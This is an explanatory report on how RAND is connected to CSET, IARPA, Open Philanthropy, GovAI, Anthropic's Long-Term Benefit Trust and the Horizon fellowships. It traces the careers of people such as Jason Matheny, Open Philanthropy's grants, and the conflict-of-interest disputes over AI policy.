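# RAND's ties to CSET, IARPA, Open Philanthropy and the AI safety community

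## What are these organisations, and who moved between them?

The RAND Corporation is a nonprofit public policy research organisation based in Santa Monica, California, and funded mostly by US federal agencies. It was founded in the years after the Second World War and still does much of its work for the military. It has separate divisions for the Air Force, the Army, homeland security, health and education. ChinaTalk's *Matheny on RAND's Legacy and Future*, an interview from about 2023, puts its staff at nearly 2,000 and its annual revenue at more than $350 million. Since 2022 RAND has also become a leading centre of research on the risks of advanced AI, and private donors pay for much of that work.

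The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA) is the research funding agency of the US intelligence community. It mostly funds outside teams at universities and companies, and its programme managers choose the problems those teams work on. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) is a think tank at Georgetown University in Washington. It opened in 2019 to study what AI and other new technologies mean for national security, and nearly all of its early money came from one donor, Open Philanthropy.

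Open Philanthropy, renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025, is a grantmaker that mainly gives away the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. It has close ties to effective altruism, a movement whose members try to find and fund the ways of doing the most good. Many of them give priority to catastrophic risks from AI. The movement overlaps with the AI safety community, meaning the researchers, funders and organisations working to prevent severe harm from advanced AI. But many AI safety researchers would not call themselves effective altruists, and a lot of effective altruist money goes to other causes, such as malaria nets and farm animal welfare.

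### Jason Matheny's route to RAND

Jason Matheny, RAND's president, connects most of these organisations. He trained in public health and economics. According to RAND's *The Future Could Be Brilliant* (2022), a profile from his first weeks in the job, he became interested in catastrophe while working on an HIV prevention programme in India, when news broke that scientists had built the polio virus in a test tube. He began reading about biotechnology and risk, and kept coming across Andrew Marshall, a former RAND researcher who ran the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment. Matheny guessed Marshall's email address and wrote to him. Marshall invited him to meet, which is how Matheny entered the national security world.

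Before entering government, Matheny worked at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, a research group that studied threats to human survival. In 2007 he published a paper in the journal *Risk Analysis* on reducing the risk of human extinction. He joined IARPA in 2009, at first to work on detecting biological weapons. He managed a forecasting programme called Aggregative Contingent Estimation (ACE), ran the agency's Office of Anticipating Surprise, and served as IARPA's director from 2015 to 2018. In 2017, while director, he gave a talk on effective altruism in government.

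Matheny became CSET's founding director in 2019. In March 2021 he moved to the Biden White House. He led policy on technology and national security there, at both the National Security Council and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, according to the official *Jason Matheny Biography* (2023) that accompanied a congressional hearing. He left in June 2022 and started at RAND on 5 July. RAND's trustees had picked him from more than 200 candidates.

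Matheny is still RAND's president and chief executive. RAND's *Leadership* page, whose lists RAND updated in April and July 2026, gives him that title, and RAND (2026) quoted him under it in May when it announced a new head for its National Security Research Division.

The 2022 profile suggests that Matheny brought some of his Oxford concerns with him. In it he joked that he hoped to be remembered for "reducing the risk of human extinction by .00000001 percent or greater". That percentage is one chance in ten billion, so with about eight billion people alive it amounts to slightly less than one life saved in expectation. The number is only impressive if one also counts all the people who would never be born after an extinction, as his 2007 paper did. Most effective altruists would recognise this reasoning. In the same profile, Matheny also discussed subjects that any president of RAND might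 have chosen: competition with China, Americans whom the economy has left behind, and what RAND calls Truth Decay, the shrinking role of facts in public life.

### A forecasting method that moved too

ACE tested whether the combined guesses of many ordinary people could predict world events, and something very similar later appeared at CSET and then at RAND. RAND describes ACE as one of the largest crowdsourcing experiments in history, with tens of thousands of participants. Its best-known offshoot is the psychologist Philip Tetlock's work on "superforecasters", people who made unusually accurate predictions without special access to secrets.

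In crowd forecasting, organisers write a question that will have a definite answer by a fixed date. Each forecaster gives a probability and can revise it as news comes in, and the platform combines these into a crowd estimate. Once the answer is known, the organisers score each forecaster, usually with the Brier score. In its simplest form, this is the square of the difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A forecaster who gave an event an 80% chance scores (0.8 − 1)², or 0.04, if it happened and 0.64 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and confident mistakes raise the score most. A relative Brier score compares a forecaster's result with other people's on the same questions, so that nobody gains by choosing easy ones.

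CSET launched its own crowd-forecasting project, Foretell, in early 2020, on software from Cultivate Labs. Policymakers care about large, vague questions, such as how relations between the United States and China will develop, but forecasters can only be scored on small, precise ones. In *Future Indices*, Page, Aiken and Murdick (2020) proposed having the crowd forecast measurable near-term trends and then linking those trends to broader scenarios.

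In January 2022 Foretell moved to the University of Maryland's Applied Research Laboratory for Intelligence and Security, a research centre funded by the US government, and became part of a larger programme called INFER. More than 2,000 people had taken part in Foretell by then. Adam Russell, the laboratory's chief scientist, told forecasters about the change in a letter, *Foretell Now Part of INFER Program Supporting U.S. Government Policymaking* (2022). He wrote that a grant from Open Philanthropy paid for INFER and that US government policymakers would define its questions.

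RAND took on the programme in February 2024, in partnership with Cultivate Labs, and relaunched it that September as the RAND Forecasting Initiative (RAND, 2024). Some of its forecasters also moved to RAND. Lennart Heim, a RAND researcher, recalled in RAND's *Forecasting Like a Pro* that he had started on Foretell and become one of its forecasting ambassadors.

The initiative has since closed. RAND keeps a read-only archive, which records 3,433 forecasters, 200,901 forecasts and 298 scored questions over seven seasons. The archive gives no closing date, but RAND still listed the initiative among its activities in March 2026, so it probably closed after that.

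The succession from Foretell onwards is documented. The link from ACE to Foretell is looser, resting on their similar methods and on Matheny, who managed ACE and later directed CSET, which built Foretell. By 2020 Tetlock's research was widely known, so CSET's staff could have taken up crowd forecasting without prompting from Matheny. INFER began while Matheny was in the White House and reached RAND about a year and a half after he did. The people and the method followed the same path, but none of this establishes that Matheny arranged each move.

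### Jeff Alstott and the centre that became RAND CAST

Jeff Alstott's career closely resembles Matheny's. He has a Cambridge doctorate on complex networks and was a programme manager at IARPA, where his portfolio covered AI, biosecurity, analytic methods and the forecasting of science and technology. He then worked at the same two White House bodies as Matheny. The National Security Council made him a director covering technology, and at the Office of Science and Technology Policy he was an assistant director who dealt with technological competition and its risks. From there he went to RAND as founding director of the Technology and Security Policy Center (TASP), which became RAND's main centre for AI policy.

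SCAI's *Jeff Alstott* (2025), a biography from an AI conference in Singapore that April, still lists TASP as his post. It also lists a role at the National Science Foundation, the main federal funder of basic science, where he ran a programme on technology forecasting and getting better returns from research spending. TASP no longer exists under that name, and RAND's *Staff* page for its successor does not include Alstott among the leaders. Neither page shows where he works now.

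On 1 October 2025, RAND merged TASP with the Meselson Center, which studied biological threats and emerging technologies, to form the RAND Center on AI, Security, and Technology (RAND CAST). Their work had overlapped for some time. TASP studied how technologies with both civilian and military uses, such as AI and biotechnology, change competition between states, while the Meselson Center worked on the security of AI systems as well as biosecurity.

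CAST is small by RAND's standards. A recruitment notice, RAND's *Associate Director of Operations, CAST*, gives about 75 full-time staff, which would be under 4% of RAND's workforce on the 2023 figure. The same notice describes that as growth over less than three years. CAST's subjects include:

- the security of AI systems against theft and attack
- the computing power and electricity that advanced AI needs
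- the misuse of AI in biology
- protection against pandemics
- "mirror life", a possible form of life made from mirror-image molecules that might endanger humans, animals and plants

CAST also runs Canary, a joint project with the AI evaluation group METR that tests what the newest models could contribute to biological harm. RAND describes much of the centre's research as independently initiated and donor-supported. Elsewhere at RAND, a federal sponsor more often pays for the study.

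CAST's founding director, Sella Nevo, had previously led the Meselson Center. He came to RAND from Google, where he ran a team that used machine learning to forecast floods, according to RAND's 2026 interview *Safeguarding the Future in the AI Era*. He has no evident history at IARPA or CSET. He does share some of effective altruism's interests. His edX biography, *Sella Nevo*, mentions that he co-founded a nonprofit offering career advice to people who want to have an impact, and that he advises ALLFED, a group that plans how to feed people after a global disaster. In the RAND interview, Nevo instead traced his motivation to a programme he joined at 13 to visit lonely Holocaust survivors. After the first afternoon, he decided that nothing he had done before had mattered.

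Nevo's leadership team at CAST includes Bill Zito (AI policy), Henry Willis (biorisk and resilience), Erich Devendorf (AI security), Steph Guerra (AI and biology) and Mark McEuen (operations). Willis also teaches at RAND's own graduate school. Matan Chorev has headed the Global and Emerging Risks division, which houses CAST, since March 2026. RAND's *Matan Chorev Appointed Vice President and Director* (2026) describes his conventional foreign policy career, with years at the State Department, the Carnegie Endowment and Harvard's Belfer Center. The two men who started RAND's AI work came through IARPA and the White House, but that path is less typical of the people running it in 2026.

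### Benjamin Buchanan's loan to the White House

Matheny and Alstott changed employers in the ordinary way. Benjamin Buchanan, who directed CSET's CyberAI project, did not. When Matheny went to the White House, he brought Buchanan in under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, which lets federal agencies borrow staff from universities and nonprofits. Buchanan's case has drawn a charge of conflict of interest. Under the Act, a borrowed employee does the government's work but stays on the home institution's payroll, and the agreement between the two sides determines who ultimately bears the cost.

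The details come from records that the Washington Examiner, a conservative newspaper, obtained under the Freedom of Information Act and described in *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (April 2026). Georgetown University continued to pay Buchanan's salary and benefits, and the federal government reimbursed it at the end of each month.

Taxpayers covered the cost of Buchanan's White House post. This avoids a common worry about such loans, which is that a donor who funds a think tank ends up paying for a federal official. CSET contributed Buchanan himself and his connection to Matheny. He kept some tie to CSET, since an official on leave still has an employer to go back to, but that is a weaker tie than a donor paying for his post.

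Critics allege a conflict of interest. They say that Buchanan came from a think tank supported by Moskovitz's money and made a policy that suited a company Moskovitz partly owned. Open Philanthropy, whose money came mainly from Moskovitz, gave CSET $97 million between 2019 and 2021, almost all of the think tank's funding in those years. Moskovitz was also a major investor in the first funding round of the AI company Anthropic in early 2021, around the time that Matheny and Buchanan joined the administration. In the White House, Buchanan helped to restrict exports of the most advanced chips to China, and the news site Semafor called him one of the policy's key architects. In 2025 Anthropic wrote to the new Trump administration urging it to keep the export controls.

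Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, had made a more general version of this accusation in 2024. In letters to federal agencies, he named Moskovitz and argued that AI fellows on such loans might be serving their organisations' funders.

Even if each step in the chain is accurate, the conclusion may not follow. Anthropic's letter came about four years after Buchanan entered government, so it is evidence that the company liked the policy, not that it asked for it. Chip controls also had supporters in both parties who had no stake in Anthropic and wanted to slow China down. The Washington Examiner reported no message or instruction from Moskovitz, Open Philanthropy or Anthropic to Buchanan. It also reported that the Trump administration "ultimately rescinded the rule restricting chip exports" but did not say which rule, and Biden's officials had issued more than one.

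Buchanan rejected the charge. He told the newspaper that he had taken leave from his professorship, had "scrupulously complied with all legal and ethics rules", and had answered only to President Biden and senior White House staff. He added that Trump's administration had used the same law to hire AI experts. The newspaper also asked RAND for a comment from Matheny but printed none. In 2025, Moskovitz moved his Anthropic stake, reportedly worth about $500 million by then, to his charity to avoid the appearance of a conflict. He did this well after Buchanan's loan began, so it did not change what he stood to gain at that earlier time.

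The newspaper noted that ties to CSET do not mean that the think tank or its donors dictated anyone's opinions, because donors often support people who already agree with them. This seems right, so the question is how the funding affected who was available for government jobs. Buchanan very likely believed in export controls regardless of who funded CSET. But Open Philanthropy's money had built up a centre full of people who had thought hard about AI and China, and when a new administration wanted such people, it hired the centre's director, who then brought in a colleague.

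## How much have Open Philanthropy and allied donors paid, and how much does RAND depend on it?

Open Philanthropy committed about $102 million to CSET between 2019 and 2021, which paid for nearly all of the new think tank. It committed about $42 million to AI-related work at RAND between 2023 and 2025. RAND has revenue of more than half a billion dollars a year and could lose that money without much trouble, but its AI centre probably couldn't.

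### The grants that built CSET

Open Philanthropy made its first grant to CSET in January 2019, giving $55 million over five years through Georgetown University to launch the centre. It explained its reasons in *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology*. It added $8 million in January 2021. A third grant, of $38.92 million over three years, followed that August, according to Good Ventures' *Center for Security and Emerging Technology — General Support (August 2021)*. Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, pays for many of the grants that Open Philanthropy chooses.

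The three grants add up to $101.9 million, but the Washington Examiner put the total at $97 million. The Examiner's figure is probably the first grant of $55 million plus the $42 million by which CSET announced that Open Philanthropy had increased its grant. The two grants of 2021 come to $46.9 million, which leaves about $5 million unexplained, too little to affect any argument about who paid for CSET. In the same announcement, CSET put its total funding for 2019 to 2025 at "more than $100 million". That total may include some money from the William and Flora Hewlett Foundation, the Public Interest Technology University Network and Georgetown, which CSET also thanked for their support.

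Open Philanthropy expected governments to act on AI more and more often, and thought the results would depend on details that nobody could foresee in 2019. It therefore paid for a supply of well-informed advisers rather than backing a particular policy. It also thought that national security officials worried too much about staying ahead technologically, a view it took from *Technology Roulette*, a report by Richard Danzig, a former Secretary of the Navy. Danzig argued that a country with the best technology can still suffer accidents, or what he called emergent effects, which arise from a whole system rather than any single part. His example was the First World War. For AI, Open Philanthropy had in mind arms races, and crises in which a state strikes first because it fears losing its weapons if it waits.

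Open Philanthropy acknowledged that it might be too early to give policymakers useful advice about advanced AI. It also warned that CSET, by drawing attention to AI and security, might bring on regulation too soon, which it thought could do harm. The case for the grant depended heavily on Matheny, and Open Philanthropy wrote that it "would need to reconsider" its support if he left.

Matheny left for the White House in March 2021. Five months later Open Philanthropy awarded CSET the $38.9 million, so it evidently thought the centre could do its work without him. Two years after that, it also began funding RAND, his next employer.

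From the beginning, one of CSET's stated goals was to supply people to government. Open Philanthropy said the centre's aims included training staff and students for "key roles within the policy community". When CSET announced the larger grant, it said its successes included former staff who had gone on to work at the National Security Council, the Office of Science and Technology Policy and Congress.

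### The gifts to RAND

Open Philanthropy's first AI-related gift to RAND came in April 2023, nine months after Matheny took over. Six more followed by September 2025.

| Date | Amount | Use |
|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | $5.5 million | Technology policy training programme; research fund |
| October 2023 | $10.5 million | The same two, plus RAND's graduate school and a new China research centre |
| April 2024 | $2.5 million | Training programme; research fund |
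| July 2024 | $5 million | Emerging technology initiatives |
| August 2024 | $6 million | TASP, RAND's main AI policy centre at the time |
| May 2025 | $2.5 million | The same four uses as in October 2023 |
| September 2025 | $10 million over three years | Canary, the AI evaluation project |
| **Total** | **$42 million** | |

The total leaves out anything given in 2026. RAND published its accounts for the year to September 2025 in April 2026, so the next set, which would show the effect of any newer gifts, will probably not appear until spring 2027.

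It also leaves out a separate $14 million that Open Philanthropy gave RAND for research on pandemic preparedness and for training people to work on it, which would bring the total to $56 million. It is debatable whether to count this as AI money, because RAND CAST works on both AI and biosecurity.

Canary is also backed by the Audacious Project, which brings donors together to fund large projects. It raised about $38 million for Canary, including about $17 million for RAND's partner, METR, according to METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024). If RAND gets the rest, its share is about $21 million. Open Philanthropy's $10 million may be part of that sum or separate from it.

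Tax returns partly confirm the announced gifts. Grantable's *The Rand Corporation*, a profile compiled from American nonprofits' filings, lists nine payments from Good Ventures to RAND in 2023 and 2024, worth $39.3 million. They include the two AI gifts of 2023, at exactly the announced amounts. The AI gifts announced up to August 2024 total only $29.5 million, so the payments must also cover other things, most likely the biosecurity gift. The $6 million gift of August 2024 does not appear as a single payment, but it may have arrived in instalments or through a different charity.

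### What it means to give money at Matheny's discretion

Open Philanthropy gave the first six gifts in the table, worth $32 million, for RAND to spend at its president's discretion, and Matheny then chose the programmes. With an ordinary project grant, by contrast, the funder and the researchers agree on a subject, a budget and usually something to deliver at the end.

This helps protect RAND's independence, because the donor doesn't commission individual studies and can't easily suppress one it dislikes. But it also means the donor is mainly choosing a person. Open Philanthropy justified the April 2023 gift by citing its admiration for Matheny's work at IARPA, CSET and the White House. A donor has little need to instruct someone with similar priorities, and Open Philanthropy had written in 2019 that Matheny broadly shared its interest in cost-effective ways of doing as much good as possible.

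The October 2023 gift is the best evidence that Matheny had some freedom to choose how to spend the money. Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives* records that part of it went to RAND's graduate school and part to the China centre, neither of which is an obvious choice for a donor worried about advanced AI. He divided the May 2025 gift among the same four uses, according to Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives (2025)*.

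The August 2024 gift was also formally at Matheny's discretion, but the funder listed it under TASP's name, and Matheny allocated the money there, according to Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Technology and Security Policy Center*. Open Philanthropy may have chosen that name after hearing his decision, but it seems at least as likely that both sides already knew where the money would go.

The gifts were also frequent, with six in 25 months. A RAND president who hopes for another has some reason to spend the latest one in ways the donor will like. Any regular funder, including the Air Force, creates the same incentive.

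Discretionary money is scarce at RAND, which makes these gifts more valuable than their size suggests. When a federal agency pays for a study of military logistics, RAND can't spend that money on AI safety. RAND has some investments that its board can direct as it likes, and they paid out about $8.4 million in fiscal 2024, according to RAND's *Consolidated Financial Statements*. The discretionary gifts that Open Philanthropy dated in the same fiscal year totaled $24 million, nearly three times as much.

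### The share of RAND's income

RAND's fiscal year runs from October to September, so the October 2023 gift falls in fiscal 2024. The following shares come from comparing each year's gifts with the audited accounts, using RAND's restated figures for 2024.

| | Fiscal 2024 | Fiscal 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy's AI-related gifts | $24.0 million | $12.5 million |
| RAND's total revenue | $510.7 million | $555.7 million |
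| Gifts as a share of revenue | 5% | 2% |
| RAND's contributions | $32.7 million | $96.7 million |
| Gifts as a share of contributions | 73% | 13% |

These percentages are based on the assumption that RAND booked each gift in full, as a contribution, in the fiscal year of its award date. The shares of total revenue would stay small under any reasonable alternative, but the shares of contributions are much less certain.

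In fiscal 2024, RAND recorded only $3.8 million of contributions as free of donor restrictions, although Open Philanthropy's discretionary gifts dated that year came to $24 million. RAND must therefore have treated much of the money as restricted to a purpose or a period, booked it in another year, or counted it as foundation grants, which its accountants generally put under contracts and grants. If RAND had also booked the $14 million biosecurity gift in fiscal 2024, Open Philanthropy's gifts would have come to $38 million, more than RAND's contributions from all donors that year. Open Philanthropy was very probably RAND's largest donor that year, but 73% is a rough estimate.

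The figure for 2025 could be too high or too low. Of the $12.5 million, $10 million is the three-year Canary grant. RAND does not record conditional grants until it meets the conditions, so some or all of that $10 million may belong to later years. Without the $10 million, Open Philanthropy's share of contributions drops to about 3%.

However, RAND's contributions nearly tripled in fiscal 2025, and RAND does not identify the source of the increase in its accounts. At the end of the year, one unnamed donor owed RAND roughly $35 million, about 68% of all the money that donors had promised and not yet paid. That is far more than the AI gifts Open Philanthropy dated in fiscal 2025, and the donor could be someone else. If Open Philanthropy did make the promise, and it is missing from the table, its share of fiscal 2025 contributions was probably well above 13%.

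RAND depends far more on the federal government than on any philanthropist. Federal agencies supplied 92% of its US contract and grant revenue in fiscal 2025, up from 89% the year before. That percentage excludes gifts and investment returns. RAND's *How We're Funded* gives a broader breakdown, covering $469.7 million in revenue after subtracting subcontracts and research RAND initiates itself. About $334 million of this (71%) came from federal agencies, 13% from contributions and 7% from foundations.

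### Why the AI centre is a different case

The donors' money makes up a small share of RAND's overall funding because government clients commission most of its research. CAST starts many of its own projects, which need other funding because no client ordered them. RAND gives this as its general reason for seeking philanthropy, which it uses for questions that may be "too big, too complex, or too new" for its clients. Research on the risks of AI systems that don't exist yet fits that description well.

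RAND doesn't give the centre's budget in its accounts or on its funding page, so the centre's dependence can't be calculated precisely. The closest figure in the accounts is a balance of $18.6 million that donors had restricted to Global and Emerging Risks, the division that houses CAST, up from $8.6 million a year earlier. But this is the money held at the end of the year, not annual income, and the division includes more than CAST.

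RAND's average spending per employee gives a crude estimate of the centre's costs. RAND spent $544 million in fiscal 2025 and had nearly 2,000 staff on the 2023 figure, or about $270,000 a head. At that rate, CAST's 75 or so people would cost around $20 million a year, and the August 2024 gift to TASP alone would cover more than a quarter of that. This is only an order-of-magnitude estimate, because researchers in other fields may cost more or less than the RAND average and CAST's predecessors were smaller. But it shows how a donor who supplies 2% of RAND's revenue could supply a large part of the AI centre's.

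CAST could replace some of this funding with federal contracts, but the government would set the research questions for that work, and CAST would then look much more like the rest of RAND.

### Other donors, IARPA and the AI companies

Several smaller donors come from the same circles as Open Philanthropy. RAND names every funder whose support reached $100,000 in fiscal 2025, without saying how much each gave. The list includes:

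- Coefficient Giving, Open Philanthropy's new name, through a charity called National Philanthropic Trust
- Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and a long-standing funder of AI safety research
- Longview, presumably Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors and has its roots in effective altruism
- Effektiv Spenden, a German organisation that directs donations to charities it considers especially effective

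RAND lists the gifts from Coefficient Giving and Longview as unrestricted. It lists those from Tallinn and Effektiv Spenden as directed, meaning the donor chose the purpose, but it does not say what the purpose was. AI or biosecurity is the natural guess for both. Grantable also lists a $1 million payment in 2024 from Founders Pledge, a charity with ties to effective altruism that helps entrepreneurs donate part of their wealth, and $333,334 from the High Tide Foundation for Canary.

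RAND's list also includes many donors with no link to the movement, such as the Gates Foundation, the Carnegie Corporation and the Charles Koch Foundation. Others on the list, including Fidelity Charitable, Vanguard Charitable and the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, pass on money from people who hold giving accounts with them. RAND usually names only the intermediary for these gifts, so the list can't show whether the original donor was, for example, an employee of an AI company.

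IARPA, which used to employ both Matheny and Alstott, is not on the list. Other intelligence and defence research bodies are, including the National Security Agency and the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency. An IARPA contract worth less than $100,000 would not appear, but there is no sign that the agency was an important client in fiscal 2025.

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Amazon and Nvidia are also missing from the list. The only large AI developer on it is Microsoft, which appears as "Microsoft (Netherlands)" among RAND's private-sector clients, with no description of the work. Microsoft can't have been a big source of income, because all of RAND's private-sector clients together brought in $2.9 million, or 0.6% of the revenue in RAND's breakdown.

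## What links RAND to GovAI, the fellowship programmes and AI companies?

RAND's strongest tie to an AI company was Matheny's seat on a trust that elects directors of Anthropic. He gave up the seat in December 2023, about three months after Anthropic announced it. RAND's other links give people less power. Researchers have worked for both RAND and the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation that began in Oxford. Donors have paid the salaries of fellows at RAND and in government offices. RAND has also produced security research that AI companies use.

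### Seats with power over a company

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors may weigh a stated public purpose against the interests of shareholders. But normally only the shareholders of such a company can elect, remove or sue its directors, which gives directors good reason to put shareholders first. Anthropic's remedy, described in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), was to give a special class of shares to five trustees with no financial stake in the company. The shares earn nothing but let the trustees elect and remove some directors, a number that rises to a majority within four years. The company must also notify the trustees of certain major changes. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors, although Anthropic's board chose the first five.

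A trustee can't stop Anthropic from releasing a dangerous model, but can vote to replace the directors who could. A large enough majority of shareholders can change the Trust without the trustees' consent. Stein-Perlman (2024) objected in *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* that Anthropic had not published the size of that majority, so outsiders couldn't tell whether the trustees could defy shareholders on anything important.

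Anthropic named Matheny as one of the first trustees on 19 September 2023. The others were:

- Neil Buddy Shah, head of the Clinton Health Access Initiative, who chaired the Trust
- Kanika Bahl, head of the development charity Evidence Action
- Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher
- Zach Robinson, interim head of the American arm of Effective Ventures, an effective altruist organisation

That autumn, RAND spokesperson Jeffrey Hiday told Politico that Matheny's seat had been reviewed for conflicts of interest and called him a "financially disinterested trustee" (*How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, 2023). Matheny left in December. A commenter on Stein-Perlman's post quoted a later note from Anthropic's website, in which the company said he had stepped down "to preempt any potential conflicts of interest" with RAND's policy work.

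This was a good reason to leave, but it had applied from the start. RAND staff helped draft the 2023 AI order, which Biden signed on 30 October, six weeks after Anthropic named Matheny. The order required developers of the largest models to report to the government, and Anthropic was an obvious candidate.

Matheny probably never used his seat's main power, which was to help choose Anthropic's directors. The first director Anthropic announced as the Trust's choice was Jay Kreps, head of the software company Confluent. Anthropic published the announcement, *Jay Kreps appointed to Board of Directors*, in May 2024, five months after Matheny left.

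Ted Cruz nevertheless treated the seat as current in September 2024, when he wrote to Matheny as the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee (2024). "You are one of five members" of the Trust, he wrote, citing Anthropic's announcement from a year earlier. Matheny had left nine months before the letter. The mistake was easy to make because Anthropic had not changed the old announcement, but commenters under Stein-Perlman's post seem to have known of the departure by the end of May 2024. The Information, a technology news site, still listed Matheny in an organisation chart of Anthropic that Pasricha (2025) compiled, last updated in November 2025.

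No current trustee comes from RAND. Kahn (2026) reported in October, in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, that the trustees are Shah, Stubbs, the former Federal Reserve chair Ben Bernanke and Richard Fontaine, who runs the Center for a New American Security. The center has also received Open Philanthropy grants for work on AI. A fifth seat has been vacant since August, when Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California judge, left the Trust to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer.

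These trustees have more power than Matheny did. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), they elect four of the company's seven directors, although one of the four seats was empty in early October and the chief executive can break ties. But Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before a planned public share sale, sets out a plan to give the founders 50.1% of the votes on most other shareholder matters. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded that the founders and employees together could overrule the Trust.

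Luke Muehlhauser had more direct power over Anthropic. He ran Open Philanthropy's AI governance grantmaking and recommended many of its gifts to RAND. He was also one of Anthropic's four directors in autumn 2023 and stayed on the board until May 2024. Open Philanthropy's gifts to RAND of October 2023 and April 2024, worth $13 million together, came while he held both roles. The four gifts from July 2024 onwards came after he had left the board.

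Anthropic said Muehlhauser left its board to focus on Open Philanthropy. Muehlhauser said the board seat conflicted with Open Philanthropy's policy advocacy. Mike Levine, an Open Philanthropy spokesperson, had earlier told Politico that Muehlhauser held no financial interest in Anthropic. He therefore didn't stand to gain financially from policies that helped the company, but as a director he had a duty to act in its interests.

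Two members of OpenAI's board also had ties to this network. Helen Toner worked at CSET and had previously worked at Open Philanthropy. Tasha McCauley was an adjunct senior management scientist at RAND, according to Cruz's letter, which gives no dates for that post. In November 2023, the board fired OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. He returned within days, and Toner and McCauley lost their seats. McCauley's post at RAND is weak evidence of a link between RAND and OpenAI, because adjuncts usually work part-time and the post gave RAND no say in how she voted on OpenAI's board.

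| Person | Seat | When the seat ended | Tie to RAND, CSET or Open Philanthropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasha McCauley | OpenAI board | November 2023 | RAND adjunct |
| Helen Toner | OpenAI board | November 2023 | CSET staff; formerly Open Philanthropy |
| Jason Matheny | Anthropic's Trust | December 2023 | RAND president; formerly CSET director |
| Luke Muehlhauser | Anthropic board | May 2024 | Open Philanthropy grantmaker |

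All four held their seats at the same time from 19 September to mid-November 2023. During those two months, people from the network had formal power over two of the leading AI companies, and Biden signed his order. Critics who describe the network as it was that autumn are right about the seats, but all four people had left them by the summer of 2024.

### Researchers at GovAI and RAND

People who change jobs take their ideas and contacts with them, although working at one organisation gives them no authority over another. The best-documented case is Lennart Heim, who was a senior research fellow at GovAI and worked at RAND from January 2024 to December 2025. He led the team at RAND CAST that studied computing power, or "compute", and taught AI policy at RAND's graduate school. He is now an independent researcher in Washington and advises governments and AI companies.

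Heim also kept a position at GovAI. His staff page there, *Lennart Heim*, lists him as an adjunct fellow and still gives his old job at RAND. So he belonged to both organisations at once for two years.

He brought with him an approach to AI policy that focuses on computing power. Training a leading model takes so much computation that it requires large numbers of specialised chips. Governments can count these chips and restrict their sale much more easily than they can control ideas or software. They can also ask the cloud companies that rent out chips to check who their biggest customers are, and use the number of operations that go into training a model as a rough guide to which models need scrutiny.

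Heim and his co-authors worked on each of these proposals and also studied their main weakness. As chips and training methods improve, a given ability takes less computation to develop, so more groups can develop it and a fixed threshold misses more of the systems that matter. But the largest developers benefit from the same improvements and may use them to stay ahead. A regulator watching compute would therefore see the newest abilities first, but would find it harder to stop older ones from spreading.

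RAND's hiring of Heim suggests that it wanted this expertise, but not that GovAI steered RAND. RAND was building a team and few people had studied the subject, so it had reason to hire him without GovAI placing him there. The shortage of experts also helps explain why the same people keep turning up at CSET, GovAI and RAND. Because of that shortage, RAND probably heard fewer objections to compute-based policies than it would have from a wider range of recruits.

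Other people moved from this network into government or companies without passing through RAND. Christiano left Anthropic's Trust in April 2024 to head AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute, a new government body. Cuéllar went from overseeing Anthropic on the public's behalf to working for it. Remco Zwetsloot, a former CSET researcher, co-founded the fellowship programme that has drawn the most criticism.

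### Fellowships and the dispute over Horizon

The Horizon Institute for Public Service pays people with technical knowledge to work in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. Open Philanthropy set aside nearly $3 million in 2022 for the first group of fellows. Levine told Politico that Horizon's founders worked as consultants to Open Philanthropy until they could set up a legal entity and pay the fellows themselves. He said that even then, Open Philanthropy took no active part in screening, training or placing fellows.

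Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, relied on three senators to help him with AI legislation: Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young. By autumn 2023 each of the three had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. So did Senator Richard Blumenthal, who was proposing licences for AI developers. His fellow had come straight from OpenAI. Current and former fellows also worked at the Departments of Defense, Homeland Security and State, and at RAND and CSET.

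RAND and Horizon were also connected through their leadership. Cruz wrote in September 2024 that Matheny sat on Horizon's board. This claim was better supported than his claim about the Trust, because the Senate Commerce Committee had checked Horizon's own website on the day of the letter. A board member can influence an organisation's budget, leadership and general direction, but there is no evidence that Matheny chose which fellow went to which senator.

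Taxpayers paid for Buchanan's time on loan to the White House, but Horizon pays its own fellows, with money that at first came largely from Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy, which had views on AI policy, was therefore funding people who helped make it.

Tim Stretton, of the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight, argued that fellows should not work on subjects in which their funder has a policy interest. He also said they should not draft bills or brief lawmakers when their backers might gain financially. David Skaggs, a former Democratic congressman who had chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, wanted full disclosure of where the fellows came from. He thought routing the money through Horizon looked like an attempt to hide its source.

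Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist who had co-written the Biden White House's blueprint for an AI bill of rights, was more concerned that Congress might get only one chance to regulate AI and could use it on speculative dangers while neglecting the harms of systems already in use. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, shared this concern and said the neglected issues could include bias, misinformation, copyright and privacy.

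Zwetsloot replied that the fellowship did not pursue particular policy goals, screen applicants for their beliefs about long-term risk or direct fellows to particular offices. He and Levine pointed out that other organisations, such as TechCongress and the American Association for the Advancement of Science, also fund technology fellows in Congress. Zwetsloot said he would prefer the government to have enough permanent experts, partly so that corporate lobbyists couldn't overpower it.

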